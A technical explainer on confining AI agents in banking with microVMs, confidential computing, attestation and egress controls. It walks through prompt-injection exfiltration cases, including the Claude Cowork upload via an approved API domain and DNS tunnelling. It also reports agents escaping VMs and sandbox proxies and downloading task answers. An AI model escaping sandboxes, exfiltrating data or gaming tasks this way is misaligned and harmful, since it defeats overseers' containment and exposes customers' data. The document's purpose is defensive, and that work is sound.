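# MicroVMs, trusted execution environments and remote attestation for running AI models and tools in financial services

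## What is being protected, and from whom

MicroVMs, trusted execution environments and remote attestation are techniques for running software on computers whose users and owners do not fully trust one another. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts in a fraction of a second and confines the code inside it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the computer's operator should be unable to read or alter. Remote attestation produces a signed report of the software in a TEE, which a distant party can check before trusting that software. All three are older than AI agents, but banks, payment networks and insurers have a new reason to care about them because agents write code, hold credentials and read customer data, often on a cloud provider's machines.

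An agent is a language model in a loop. The model plans a step, calls a tool, reads the result and plans the next step. Tool execution means running whatever the model has asked for, which may be a database query, a request to another company's service, or a program the model has just written.

### A payments reconciliation agent

Reconciliation means making a firm's records agree with other parties' records. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, the Forrester analyst Indranil Bandyopadhyay describes it as comparing data across internal ledgers, counterparties' confirmations and outside bank statements. Rules-based software already does most of this. Marco Argenti, chief information officer at Goldman Sachs, told American Banker that banks still employ thousands of people to do such work because some cases fit no rule. Goldman wants its agents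 to handle these exceptions.

Take a bank that gives its exceptions to an agent. Overnight, a payment of £48,200 to a supplier in York comes back because the address has no country code. The agent then works as follows:

1. It reads the returned payment message and the remittance note that the payer attached.
2. It queries the bank's ledger for the invoice and the supplier's earlier payments, using a credential (a password or token) that the bank has issued to it.
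3. The model writes a short Python script to compare several thousand ledger rows with a bank statement, and the bank's platform runs the script.
4. It proposes a correction, with the beneficiary's details filled in, and queues it for a clerk to approve.

The example is invented but close to practice. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, a case study of the American bank BNY, describes an agent that reads the vendor address on a cross-border payment, calls a mapping service to work out which York the payer meant, checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Microsoft, which has an interest in the results because it sells BNY cloud services and AI software, reports that validations that took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. A second BNY agent drafts replies to clients who ask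 why a transfer has not settled, and a manager reviews each draft before it goes out, as PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) reported. The AI company Anthropic offers a ready-made "general ledger reconciler", and in its guide for financial firms, *Claude for the financial industry*, analysts approve the output before anything passes to later steps. Unlike BNY's payment agent, the invented agent also writes and runs its own code.

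The bank may own few of the machines involved. BNY runs its AI platform partly on Microsoft's cloud. Firms can use Anthropic's models through Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and can also have Anthropic host the whole agent. In the example, the bank rents machines from a cloud provider to run the agent and its scripts, and a separate model provider hosts the language model. The cloud provider is then the operator, the party that administers the physical machine and the software that divides it among customers.

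*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey from Imperial College London of confidential computing for agents, divides an agent into five layers, which helps locate what needs protection. Perception covers what the agent takes in, here the payment message and the remittance note. Planning is the model's choice of what to do next. Memory holds the conversation so far, notes on past cases and the agent's credentials. Action, or tool execution, covers the ledger query and the Python script. Coordination is passing work to other agents, and would apply if the bank had a second agent tell the customer about the delay.

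### The parties and what each could do wrong

| Party | What it can reach | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | The agent's instructions, its credentials, the ledger | An employee gives the agent more access than the job needs, or copies customer data out of its logs |
| The model provider | Every prompt the agent sends | The provider keeps payment records too long, or an update changes how the model treats exceptions |
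| The cloud operator | The memory, disks and network of the rented machine | A dishonest or hacked administrator reads the ledger token out of memory, alters a query result, or switches the machine off |
| Other tenants | The same physical processor | Another customer's code breaks out of its own virtual machine, or infers secrets from the timing of shared caches |
| Outside attackers | Any text the agent will read | A payer hides an instruction to the agent in a remittance note |
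| The agent | Everything its credentials permit | It writes a destructive script, or proposes paying the wrong account |

Forough and colleagues list fewer adversaries: outside attackers, compromised tenants, a malicious operator and a compromised agent. Confidential computing exists chiefly to defeat the malicious operator. A bank has to add its own staff and the model provider to the list. Bandyopadhyay warns that trade details and client data flow to the model, so a bank needs to know where the model runs and what the vendor retains. Bandyopadhyay also warns that a bank that builds critical work around one provider takes on the risk of that provider's outages and price changes.

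The last two rows of the table are closely connected. In ordinary business software, programmers fix the logic in advance and keep it separate from the data. Forough and colleagues point out that in an agent, the model selects which tools to call based on the text it is given, and it cannot reliably distinguish a legitimate instruction from one that an attacker has planted in a document. Planting such an instruction is called prompt injection. The attacker needs no password and may only have to add a sentence to the remittance note requesting the supplier's full payment history "for verification". The agent would then fetch the history with a valid credential. Their real-world example is EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without any action by the user.

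Agents can also do damage with no attacker present. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, an opinion article for bankers, Galletti (2026) describes an agent that takes an unexpected action in pursuit of its assigned goal and so creates a weakness that staff may not notice at the time. The problem can then compound as the agent keeps working inside the bank's systems. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents, classifies agents as untrusted components of the system they run on. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) also distrust what agents run: model-generated commands, third-party scripts fetched on the spot, and tool plugins of unknown origin.

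### Some terms from computing and cryptography

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, and other programs can use these only through it. A *process* is a running program. The kernel keeps each process's memory separate from the memory of other processes.

A *container* is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a private view of files and network. All the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let code in one container reach everything else on the machine. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The *hypervisor* is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them isolated from each other. MicroVMs, such as those that Amazon's Firecracker creates, are virtual machines with very few simulated devices, so hostile code has less to attack.

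In a trusted execution environment (TEE), as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes it, an encryption engine encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. A *confidential VM* is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE. Intel's version of the technology is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

A cryptographic *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file or program. Anyone can compute it, changing one character gives a completely different result, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner signed it and that nobody has changed it since. In remote attestation, the hardware uses both. It hashes the software it loads to produce a *measurement*,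 then signs that measurement. A bank can then compare the measurement with the one it expects before releasing a ledger credential.

RAND also uses "attestation" to mean assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. This second sense can mislead an auditor, because a hardware measurement does not provide those assurances.

### Two barriers that face opposite ways

A microVM protects the host from the workload, and a TEE does the reverse. Intel's *Confidential Containers Made Easy* distinguishes two related products in these terms. Kata Containers run each workload in a lightweight virtual machine, which protects the host and the other workloads from it. Confidential Containers add a TEE, which protects the workload from infrastructure that its owner does not trust.

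Designers of microVMs and TEEs make opposite assumptions about whom to trust. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a microVM system for agents, assumes that the attacker controls everything inside the virtual machine, including the agent and the kernel's view of the system, but that the host is trustworthy. Forough and colleagues assume that the operator controls the hypervisor and can read any unprotected memory, but that the TEE contains the code its owner meant to trust.

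Suppose a planted instruction leads the reconciliation agent to write a script that attacks the kernel. A container shares the host's kernel, so a successful attack exposes every other workload on the machine. In a microVM, the script runs on the guest's own kernel and must also defeat the hypervisor to reach anything outside. Encrypting memory does not stop the script, because the processor decrypts it and runs it like any other program. A confidential VM still confines the script, but the hypervisor provides that confinement, as it does for an ordinary virtual machine, and the encryption adds nothing to it. Edera's *Mind the Gap*, a page from a company that sells isolation software, states that confidential computing does not protect a host from a compromised workload, such as an application with a malicious component.

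A TEE does not protect one part of its contents from another. A bank might put an agent in a confidential VM together with a supervisor program that checks what the agent does. This protects both from the operator, but *Airlock* (2026) points out that an agent that turns hostile could still attack the supervisor, and proposes putting the supervisor in a separate confidential VM.

If the script is harmless but the thief is an administrator at the cloud provider, the administrator can pause the microVM and copy its memory, which contains customers' names, account numbers and the token for the ledger. The microVM cannot prevent this, because the hypervisor that confines it can also read its memory. Copying the memory of a confidential VM would yield only encrypted data, provided that the hardware works as intended. The administrator could still switch the machine off, and Forough and colleagues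 state that confidential computing does not guarantee availability.

A bank that worries about both the script and the administrator therefore needs both barriers, but neither would help in a third case. The ledger lists two suppliers with nearly the same name, one in York in England and the other in York in Western Australia. The agent picks the wrong one and fills in that firm's account. The clerk, who has a long queue, approves the payment, and £48,200 goes to a company that was not owed it. No code has escaped, no administrator has looked at anything, and an attestation report would list exactly the software the bank expected. Forough and colleagues write that a TEE will "faithfully execute" flawed behaviour, because attestation can establish which code and model are running but not whether their goals are right.

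Other controls have to catch this kind of error. Bandyopadhyay notes that ordinary software can check many outputs in trade accounting, for example by comparing a settlement amount the model extracts with the ledger entry. That check would miss the wrong York unless somebody had programmed it to compare the supplier as well. A blunter control is to withhold the power to pay. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in October 2026 large American banks did this to the outside agents that customers use, which can see accounts but cannot move money on their own. A bank can restrict its own agents in the same way by issuing them a credential that lets them read the ledger and file proposals but not release a payment.

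### How widely firms use confidential computing

Confidential computing is the industry's name for processing data inside attested TEEs. The commonly cited adoption figures come from *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025), a white paper by the market research firm IDC, which surveyed 600 IT leaders across 15 industries in July 2025. Of these, 18% said their organisation had confidential computing in production, 57% said it was piloting or testing it, and a further 19% planned to deploy it within two years. Among the 100 respondents in financial services, 37% reported having it in production, about twice the overall share, and 58% reported piloting or testing it.

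The Confidential Computing Consortium sponsored the white paper. The Linux Foundation's press release on the results, *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* (2025), says that the consortium commissioned the research and that its members include hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. Many of these members sell confidential computing technology. Forough and colleagues repeat the figures in their introduction without naming the sponsor.

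There are reasons besides sponsorship to read the survey's numbers cautiously, though sponsorship does not make them wrong. Every respondent worked weekly on specifying or developing systems for confidential or regulated data, so the sample leans towards organisations with a use for confidential computing. The headline figure of 75% of organisations "already using" the technology includes pilots. Only 100 respondents were from financial services, so even with a random sample the 37% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Edera, a vendor with its own interest in emphasising the gaps, says that few organisations run confidential computing at scale in production. Both the survey and Edera could be right, since a firm with one small protected workload can truthfully answer that it is in production.

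The adoption question also covered every kind of confidential computing, so its results don't show how many banks run agents inside TEEs. AI seems to have been a minor motive for adoption in mid-2025. In the white paper's appendix, 17% of financial respondents called the general security of AI systems a top priority, while 89% said the same of protecting workloads from outside attackers.

The fears respondents reported match the parties in the example more closely. In financial services, 88% of respondents said they needed to improve their preparation against a breach by an administrator at their cloud provider. 85% said the same of a breach by another tenant, though only 40% of the whole sample picked out that threat. Of all respondents, 84.5% named validating attestation chains of trust as an obstacle to adoption. A bank would need this step to check that the environment holding its ledger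 token is genuine.

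## How a microVM confines code that a model writes

The bank's platform runs the reconciliation agent's Python script before anyone at the bank has read it, so the script must run where it cannot damage anything else if it is faulty or malicious.

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, wrote Firecracker for this kind of problem. AWS has used it since 2018 in Lambda, which runs customers' short programs on request. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the software as a virtual machine monitor, a program that creates virtual machines and simulates their devices. It depends on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines on the processor. Firecracker and KVM together make up the hypervisor.

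### One script, from request to result

Suppose the bank's platform works much as Lambda does. The script then goes through these steps:

1. The agent's software sends the script and the ledger rows to the platform's front end, which checks that the caller has permission.
2. A placement service picks a server with spare memory and processor time. In Lambda this typically takes less than 20 milliseconds.
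3. On that server, a program called the jailer sets up a restricted area and starts one Firecracker process inside it. The platform tells Firecracker which kernel and disk image to use, how much memory to allot, and how heavily the microVM may use the disk and network.
4. Firecracker loads a small Linux kernel straight into the microVM's memory and the kernel boots. Alternatively, Firecracker restores a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a microVM that has already booted.
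5. A small control program inside the microVM receives the script and the data over a network connection, and starts Python.
6. The script runs, and the control program sends the output back over the same connection.
7. The platform kills the Firecracker process. This ends the microVM, and the host takes back its memory.

The output needs as much suspicion as the script. The control program shares the microVM with code that may be hostile, so Agache and colleagues treat the program's connection to the server as a security boundary. Agents face a further risk because the model reads the output. A script could print a prompt injection, and no virtual machine would stop it, because the microVM is meant to return text.

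### The layers around the script

Most of the script's instructions run directly on the processor, which is why virtual machines are fast. But the processor runs them in a guest mode, in which it translates every memory address using a table that KVM controls. The table has no entries for memory outside the microVM, so the script cannot refer to another customer's data. When the guest attempts something that needs the host, such as reading from a disk, the processor pauses the guest and hands control to KVM, which handles the request or passes it to Firecracker.

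Agache and colleagues assume that the code may take full control of the guest kernel, and they designed the rest of the system to confine the code even if it does.

An attacker would next look at the simulated devices, because each is host code that processes data from the guest. QEMU, a widely used general-purpose monitor, can simulate more than 40 devices and had over 1.4 million lines of code in 2020. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines, written in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. It offered a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of an old keyboard controller, whose code took fewer than 50 lines. Its engineers gave the guest a bare disk instead of a shared folder because filesystem code is large and complex, and a bare disk keeps much of it out of the guest's reach.

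Because Firecracker leaves out so many features, the 2020 version could not run Windows without significant changes and did not support graphics processors. It is therefore better suited to running the scripts an agent writes than to running the language model itself.

The jailer limits the damage if the script exploits a bug in Firecracker and takes control of it. Before the guest boots, the jailer gives the Firecracker process a nearly empty view of the file system and its own view of processes and the network, and removes its administrator privileges. It also filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, such as opening a file. Agache and colleagues allowed Firecracker 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, plus 30 device-control commands, of which KVM needs 22. By comparison, they cite research that found a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224 system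 calls.

Resource limits protect other microVMs on the same host from a script that uses too much memory, processor time, disk or network capacity. The platform fixes the microVM's memory and number of processors when it starts. Firecracker limits disk and network use with a token bucket, an allowance that each operation draws down and that refills at a steady rate. The guest cannot raise its own allowance because the limiter runs outside it. For finer control of processor time, Firecracker relies on the host's standard Linux tools.

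None of this fully prevents side-channel attacks, in which one tenant infers another's secrets from shared hardware. Agache and colleagues write that no single layer can stop all such attacks. AWS switches off the feature that lets two threads share a processor core on its Lambda hosts, and it does not merge identical memory pages from different guests there. A bank that runs Firecracker on its own servers has to apply these settings itself.

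### Speed and density

Older virtual machines took seconds to start, so firms often chose containers. Agache and colleagues reported in 2020 that Firecracker started running application code in under 125 milliseconds, could create up to 150 microVMs per second on one host, and added less than 5 MB of memory to each. When they started 50 at a time, 99% of the microVMs booted within 146 milliseconds, excluding configuration time. The small kernel matters as much as the monitor, because the standard Ubuntu kernel took an extra 900 milliseconds in the same tests.

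Memory overhead limits how many microVMs fit on a server. Measured overhead per VM was about 3 MB for Firecracker, 13 MB for Intel's Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU. A server with 1 TB of memory can hold roughly 8,000 Lambda functions of 128 MB, the smallest size at that time. For that many functions, Firecracker would add about 24 GB of overhead and QEMU around 1 TB, as much as the functions themselves use.

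Firecracker's headline figures have barely changed. Its website still lists a boot time under 125 milliseconds, a creation rate of 150 microVMs per second and a memory overhead of less than 5 MiB each, with five simulated devices. The larger gain has come from snapshots, which skip the boot. Firecracker's documentation sets a target of under 8 milliseconds for resuming a small microVM on Intel processors and under 3 milliseconds on ARM. These targets cover only the restore, and a bank would also wait for the microVM to be placed on a server, the data to transfer and the script to run.

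A platform can hide the boot time by keeping a pool of microVMs already booted. Agache and colleagues use Little's law to calculate the average pool size, which is the rate of creation multiplied by the time each creation takes. If the bank's agents start 40 scripts a second and a boot takes 0.125 seconds, the platform needs a pool of five. Using a new microVM for every script therefore adds little delay and requires few spare microVMs, which weakens the main argument for reusing old ones.

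### Containers, gVisor and Kata Containers

| | What handles the script's system calls | What still separates the script from the host | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, behind a filter | Only the correctness of that kernel | A tight filter breaks some programs |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as a normal program | The substitute kernel, then a narrow set of calls to the host's kernel | Slower, above all with heavy disk or network use |
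| Kata Containers | A guest kernel for each group of containers | The virtual machine monitor and KVM | Needs access to hardware virtualisation |
| Firecracker | A guest kernel for each microVM | Firecracker, the jailer and KVM | Same hardware need, and few devices |

An ordinary container depends on its system-call filter, which is hard to set for an agent. A bank can list the calls that its own payment software makes and block the rest, but it cannot do that for a script that has not been written yet and may import any Python package. Allowing more calls lets the script reach more of the host's kernel.

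In May, AWS (2026) warned customers about a class of Linux kernel bugs that let an ordinary user gain administrator rights. In a container, those rights extend to the shared kernel, but in a microVM they extend only to the microVM's own kernel, which the platform soon deletes.

gVisor, from Google, keeps the container format but answers most system calls itself. *Sandboxing and Workload Isolation*, an article from the hosting company Fly.io written in 2020, explains that Linux has almost 400 system calls and that gVisor can reproduce nearly all of Linux while using fewer than 20 of them. The price at that time was a slowdown in the low double digits of a per cent. gVisor's author teams chose a memory-safe language, Go, for the same reason that Amazon chose Rust. The article rates both gVisor and Kata as probably better than a locked-down container.

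With Kata Containers, each microVM holds one pod (a group of containers that run together), and staff can keep using Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers. The Stack reports that Azure uses Kata to isolate pods and that Google's Agent Sandbox can run on either Kata or gVisor. IBM's cloud division has started using Kata where AI agents generate and run code. Kata can use Firecracker as its monitor, so choosing one doesn't necessarily rule out the other.

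An ordinary container is a weaker choice than gVisor or a microVM for running code that nobody has reviewed. The choice between gVisor and a microVM is closer, and may depend on which servers the bank can rent. A microVM runs efficiently only with direct access to the processor's virtualisation features, and on Amazon's Kubernetes service the bank would have to rent whole physical servers to run microVMs with Kata.

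### AWS Lambda MicroVMs

Until recently, a firm that wanted a Firecracker microVM for each agent session had to run much of the infrastructure itself or use a more restricted service. On 22 June 2026, AWS (2026) announced Lambda MicroVMs, a managed service for running code that users or AI models have written. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026) compares it with Google's gVisor sandbox and Azure's sessions on Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor.

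The bank uploads its code and instructions for installing the software the code needs. Lambda starts a clean microVM, follows the instructions, launches the application and saves a snapshot of the disk and memory. Each later microVM starts from that snapshot with the application already running. It gets its own identifier and web address, and callers need a token to reach it, which expires and works only on named ports.

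In *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, AWS promises each session a dedicated microVM with "no shared kernel and no shared resources between users". The kernel claim follows from Firecracker's design. The resources claim is best read as describing what the software can reach, because Firecracker hosts normally run many customers' microVMs on the same physical processors. At launch, a microVM could have up to 16 virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and 32 GB of disk, and the service ran only on ARM processors and in five regions. Ireland was the only region in Europe, which would matter to a bank that must keep data in a particular country.

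A session can last up to eight hours, and AWS's *Running and using MicroVMs* states that this limit includes suspended time. When no requests arrive for a set period, Lambda can save the microVM's memory and disk and stop charging for computation, then restore them when the next request comes. This suits an agent that waits for a clerk. But if Lambda suspends the reconciliation agent's microVM, it also stores a copy of the customer names and ledger rows in its memory.

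The service leaves some of the isolation to the customer. *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs* (2026) points out that the customer's application must track which microVM belongs to which tenant and when to clean up. If the bank's software sends one client's request to another client's microVM, Firecracker will run it without an error.

The bank also chooses the microVM's permissions. According to AWS's *Security and permissions*, it can run a microVM without a role, the identity that gives code access to other AWS services. A script that only compares the rows it has received needs no such access. But without a role, Lambda writes no runtime logs, so a bank that wants an audit trail should grant a role that can only write logs.

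### What a snapshot copies

Starting from a snapshot is fast because every new microVM is a clone. Marc Brooker, one of Firecracker's authors, writes that clones have the same memory and even the same processor registers, which is a problem because most modern distributed systems rely on machines being able to produce unique or random values (Brooker, 2022).

Computers usually produce random numbers from a hidden internal state, so two clones with the same state will produce the same numbers. If two copies of the reconciliation agent create the same reference for their proposed corrections, one proposal may overwrite the other in the clerk's queue. Repeated numbers can do more harm in encryption, because many schemes need a number that the sender never uses twice with the same key. Clones that repeat it can expose the contents of their messages.

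Linux can fix part of this problem. FOSDEM's *#snapsafety*, the summary of a 2024 conference talk, describes a feature that notifies the guest kernel when its virtual machine has been cloned, so that the kernel can refresh its random state. Ordinary programs may not be notified. A program that gets random bytes from the kernel each time should be safe, but one that took a starting value before the snapshot and has kept its own state since then will generate the same values in each clone. Python's `random` module does this if the snapshot contains a Python process that has already loaded it.

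AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises customers to create identifiers, secrets and random values only after a microVM has started. AWS supplies a patched, clone-safe version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The service also calls a start-up routine in each new microVM, which the bank can use to reset anything that must be unique. No outside requests reach the application until that routine has finished.

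If the application fetches a secret, such as the ledger token, while Lambda is building the image, that secret goes into the snapshot and then into every microVM that starts from it. A planted script in any of those microVMs could search for it. AWS's *Best practices for Lambda MicroVMs* recommends one role for building images and another for running them. The bank can then build the image under a role that has no access to the ledger, so the snapshot contains no ledger token.

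A suspended session's credentials may have expired by the time it resumes. AWS provides a routine for resuming sessions, in which the application can renew its credentials and reopen its connections.

### Leftovers between customers

A microVM that serves one request after another can leak data between requests even if the hypervisor has no flaw. Ordinary AWS Lambda functions reuse microVMs in this way. Agache and colleagues give the example of a program that adds one to a counter on every call. The result rises with each call because the same process is still running and has kept the old value. AWS never used the same microVM for two different functions, and it recycled each one within 12 hours. But a single function can serve many of a firm's clients, so one client's data could still leak to another.

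Suppose a payments company runs one reconciliation function for 50 banks. The script for bank A writes a temporary file, and the next request in the same microVM comes from bank B. Bank B's script can read the file unless the developers remembered to delete it. In 2025 AWS introduced a tenant isolation mode for Lambda. AWS's *re:Invent 2025* says that requests from one tenant never reach an environment that has served another. All tenants still share the function's code and its role, so the setting does not narrow what the code may do elsewhere in AWS.

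Reusing a microVM is also risky when it serves only one customer. A malicious script could alter a Python package in the microVM, and every later script in the session would load the altered version. One bad remittance note at the start of an eight-hour session could affect every case the agent handles in that session. Using a separate microVM for each payment case would limit the damage to one case, and start times this short would add little delay.

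### How well the boundary has held

Firecracker's own code has had flaws. In January 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) disclosed one in the jailer that, in some circumstances, let a user overwrite files on the host. In April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) disclosed another, which Anthropic had reported, in an optional way of connecting devices; the default setting was not vulnerable. AWS said that neither flaw affected its own services, in the jailer's case because it already restricted access to the relevant folder. A bank that runs Firecracker itself would have had to restrict that access too.

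KVM is a bigger concern, because it lies beneath Firecracker and is larger. Agache and colleagues put it at 120,000 lines in 2020, more than twice Firecracker's size. The second half of 2026 was a bad period for it:

- In July, Le Monde Informatique's *Une vieille faille dans l'hyperviseur KVM menace les serveurs Linux* covered the repair of a critical flaw that had been there for a long time.
- In October, Wallen, in *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability*, reported one that could let a guest escape to its host.
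- In November, The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reported that researchers had read 127 GB of a cloud provider's memory from inside a guest. It affected AMD machines with nested virtualisation, which lets a virtual machine run virtual machines of its own.

A small monitor does not protect against a bug in the layer below it. Whether a flaw of this kind threatens a particular Firecracker host depends on the host's processor and on which features the operator has switched on.

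Capable models are now also part of the threat. In August 2026, *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reported that a cyber-capable model escaped an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine but did not escape Firecracker in the time given. This is good evidence that Firecracker is harder to escape, but it only weakly supports the claim that Firecracker would contain such a model, since the company tested one model for a limited time and thinks that more time might have changed the result.

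The first practical defence is to remove whatever the script does not need. The April flaw could not affect a firm that had left the optional device connection off, though AWS notes that leaving it off may slow disk and network traffic. A script that compares ledger rows needs neither that connection nor nested virtualisation, so both should be off.

Patches must reach both Firecracker and the host's kernel quickly. Trail of Bits now considers a Linux distribution with rapid updates a requirement, because a capable agent can find fixes that have not yet been installed on the machine it runs on. AWS replaces each Lambda host with a newly built system image rather than repairing it in place, then checks that the change has reached the whole fleet. A bank that rents microVMs depends on its provider to patch quickly, while one that runs its own must patch just as quickly itself.

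The remaining measures limit how long attackers can work and what they can keep. AWS recommends a fixed end time for every microVM, mainly to control costs, but this also cuts short an attack that needs hours. The reconciliation script should finish in minutes, so the bank could set the limit at ten minutes instead of the eight-hour maximum. The bank should then start the next case from a clean snapshot, so that an unfinished attack has to start over.

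## Controlling what leaves the microVM

Egress control is the set of rules on what network traffic may leave an environment. It matters because a script can steal data without breaking out of its microVM. If the rules let the script open a network connection, it can send the bank's ledger rows to an outside server in one ordinary web request, which the hypervisor will carry like any other.

The reconciliation agent's Python script can run with no network access, but the agent itself needs some. It has to reach the language model, the ledger and the clerk's queue, and a few of its scripts may need to download a Python package. Any of these connections could also carry data out.

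### Default deny and name lookups

The usual starting point is default deny, which means blocking all traffic except what the job needs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for running agents on Kubernetes, typically gives the sandboxes that run code no outside access. The agent can reach only DNS, a gateway and one model endpoint. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and carry out the agent's requests. The rules have to list outside services by domain name because their IP addresses change.

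A program can leak data through the domain name system (DNS), which it asks for a server's address before connecting. For example, a script could look up a name made of a customer's account number followed by the attacker's domain, and the attacker's DNS server would receive the account number. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* warns that lookups through AWS's standard resolver do not pass through its network firewall, so a bank would also need AWS's separate DNS filter to catch them. *Tracekit Box* cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI about a research agent in a training sandbox that reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS.

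A script can also skip the DNS lookup and connect directly to an IP address. AWS's *Agent Sandbox on EKS*, a design for Amazon's Kubernetes service, therefore uses both a DNS proxy, which returns an empty answer for any name not on the approved list, and a packet filter, which drops connections to unapproved addresses. The two kinds of block appear in different logs. Staff who watch only the map of network connections will miss blocked lookups, because the program never tries to connect after a lookup fails.

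### Lists of allowed destinations

Allowlists can get long. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in locked-down environments and let them reach 205 domains. Its list was adapted from the default for Anthropic's Claude Code on the web. A reconciliation agent should need only a few domains.

A program can use an approved domain name to reach an unapproved destination. Whoever controls a domain can point it at an address inside the bank's network, and a program can request one host and then name another when it sets up the encrypted connection. The proxy in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a design for testing coding agents, rejects both.

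Even an approved service may do more than the bank intended. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which covers training models in sandboxes, gives an example from coding tasks in Go. The public service that supplies Go packages also supplied later versions of the code that the model was supposed to repair, so the model could download the answer. *Tracekit Box* points out that the same service can also leak data, because it fetches packages from whatever host the request names. An agent could put customer data in a request that names an attacker's host, and the service would pass the data on.

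### Proxies that inspect requests

A proxy makes outside connections on the agent's behalf, which gives the bank a place to check them. AWS's proxy inspects traffic before it looks up the domain name, before it sends the request, and after the response arrives. According to AWS's *How does Network Firewall Proxy work?*, it can filter on a request's headers or a response's content only if it decrypts TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic. Without decryption, a proxy can identify a connection's destination but can't read its contents.

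The proxy in *Avalon-M1* looks inside encrypted connections, and its rules can match the host, the path and the type of request. A bank could use such rules to let a script download packages from a registry but not upload anything to it. The proxy can also log what a policy would block without blocking it, which would help a bank find out what access a new agent needs. It can change policy during a session, so a bank could install packages under a loose policy and switch to a strict one before the agent's first command. The switch closes every connection opened under the old rules.

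Attackers can also target the proxy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that internal OpenAI models escaped an evaluation sandbox through a vulnerable package proxy that was meant to give them only limited access.

### Private endpoints

The reconciliation agent can get much of what it needs from inside the bank, without using the internet. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service that hosts agents and runs their code, can connect them to a customer's private network within AWS. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* says that agents connected this way have no internet access by default. The customer can restrict them further, for example to a single port on one database.

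Private endpoints extend this arrangement to AWS services such as S3 storage. But a script with a private route to S3 could still copy the ledger rows to an attacker's S3 bucket without the data crossing the internet. AWS recommends an endpoint policy that blocks access to any bucket outside the customer's organisation.

The name of a network setting can suggest more isolation than the setting provides. For example, AWS documents that code running in AgentCore's code interpreter can still reach S3 when the network setting is "Sandbox".

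### Data that left through an approved domain

In 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described a leak of this kind in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and a proxy limited where that code could connect. Anthropic's own API, the interface through which software calls its models, had to be on the list because Cowork cannot work without it. An outside party then disclosed the following attack:

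1. A malicious file in the user's folder contains hidden instructions and an API key that belongs to the attacker.
2. Claude reads the file, follows the instructions and opens other files in the folder.
3. It uploads those files to Anthropic's file-storage service, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy sees an approved destination and lets the upload through, and the files arrive in the attacker's Anthropic account.

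The virtual machine had worked as designed, but permission to call the model had also allowed file uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now prefers to call it a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function that anyone can reach through it.

The reconciliation agent would be exposed in the same way. It sends payment records to its model provider all day, and a rule that checks only the destination cannot distinguish the bank's account from an attacker's account with the same provider. The model's own judgement is an unreliable safeguard, since it failed in this attack and in an internal exercise in which Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside server.

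Anthropic's fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to the API. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, code that takes full control of a guest can interfere with other programs there, including the proxy. For cloud sessions, now the default, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a proxy outside the sandbox that the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass.

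*Who Grades the Agent?* addresses the same weakness by restricting which requests reach the model provider. A relay outside the sandbox adds the provider's key to each request, so the agent never holds it. By default, the relay forwards only requests to run the model, so an upload would fail whichever key it carried. This is probably the better design for the reconciliation agent, which needs its provider only to run the model.

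### Tracekit Box

The controls above determine what may leave the microVM, but they often record their decisions in an ordinary log that the machine's administrator could edit. *Tracekit Box*, an open-source system that Bravish Ghosh of Cygnux Labs described in October 2026, adds a signed record of each decision.

Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The guest can communicate only through vsock, a direct channel to the host, which has one port for commands, one for outgoing web traffic and one for start-up settings. A program on the host serves these ports. Before it starts a command, opens a connection or accepts a changed file, it asks a separate program, the signer, which applies a policy and signs the decision. An outgoing connection to a host on the allowlist goes through these steps:

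1. The guest asks the host's proxy for a connection to a named server. It cannot make DNS queries itself.
2. The proxy looks up the name and refuses private addresses, including the cloud's metadata service, which can hand out credentials.
3. The signer allows or refuses the connection and signs the result.
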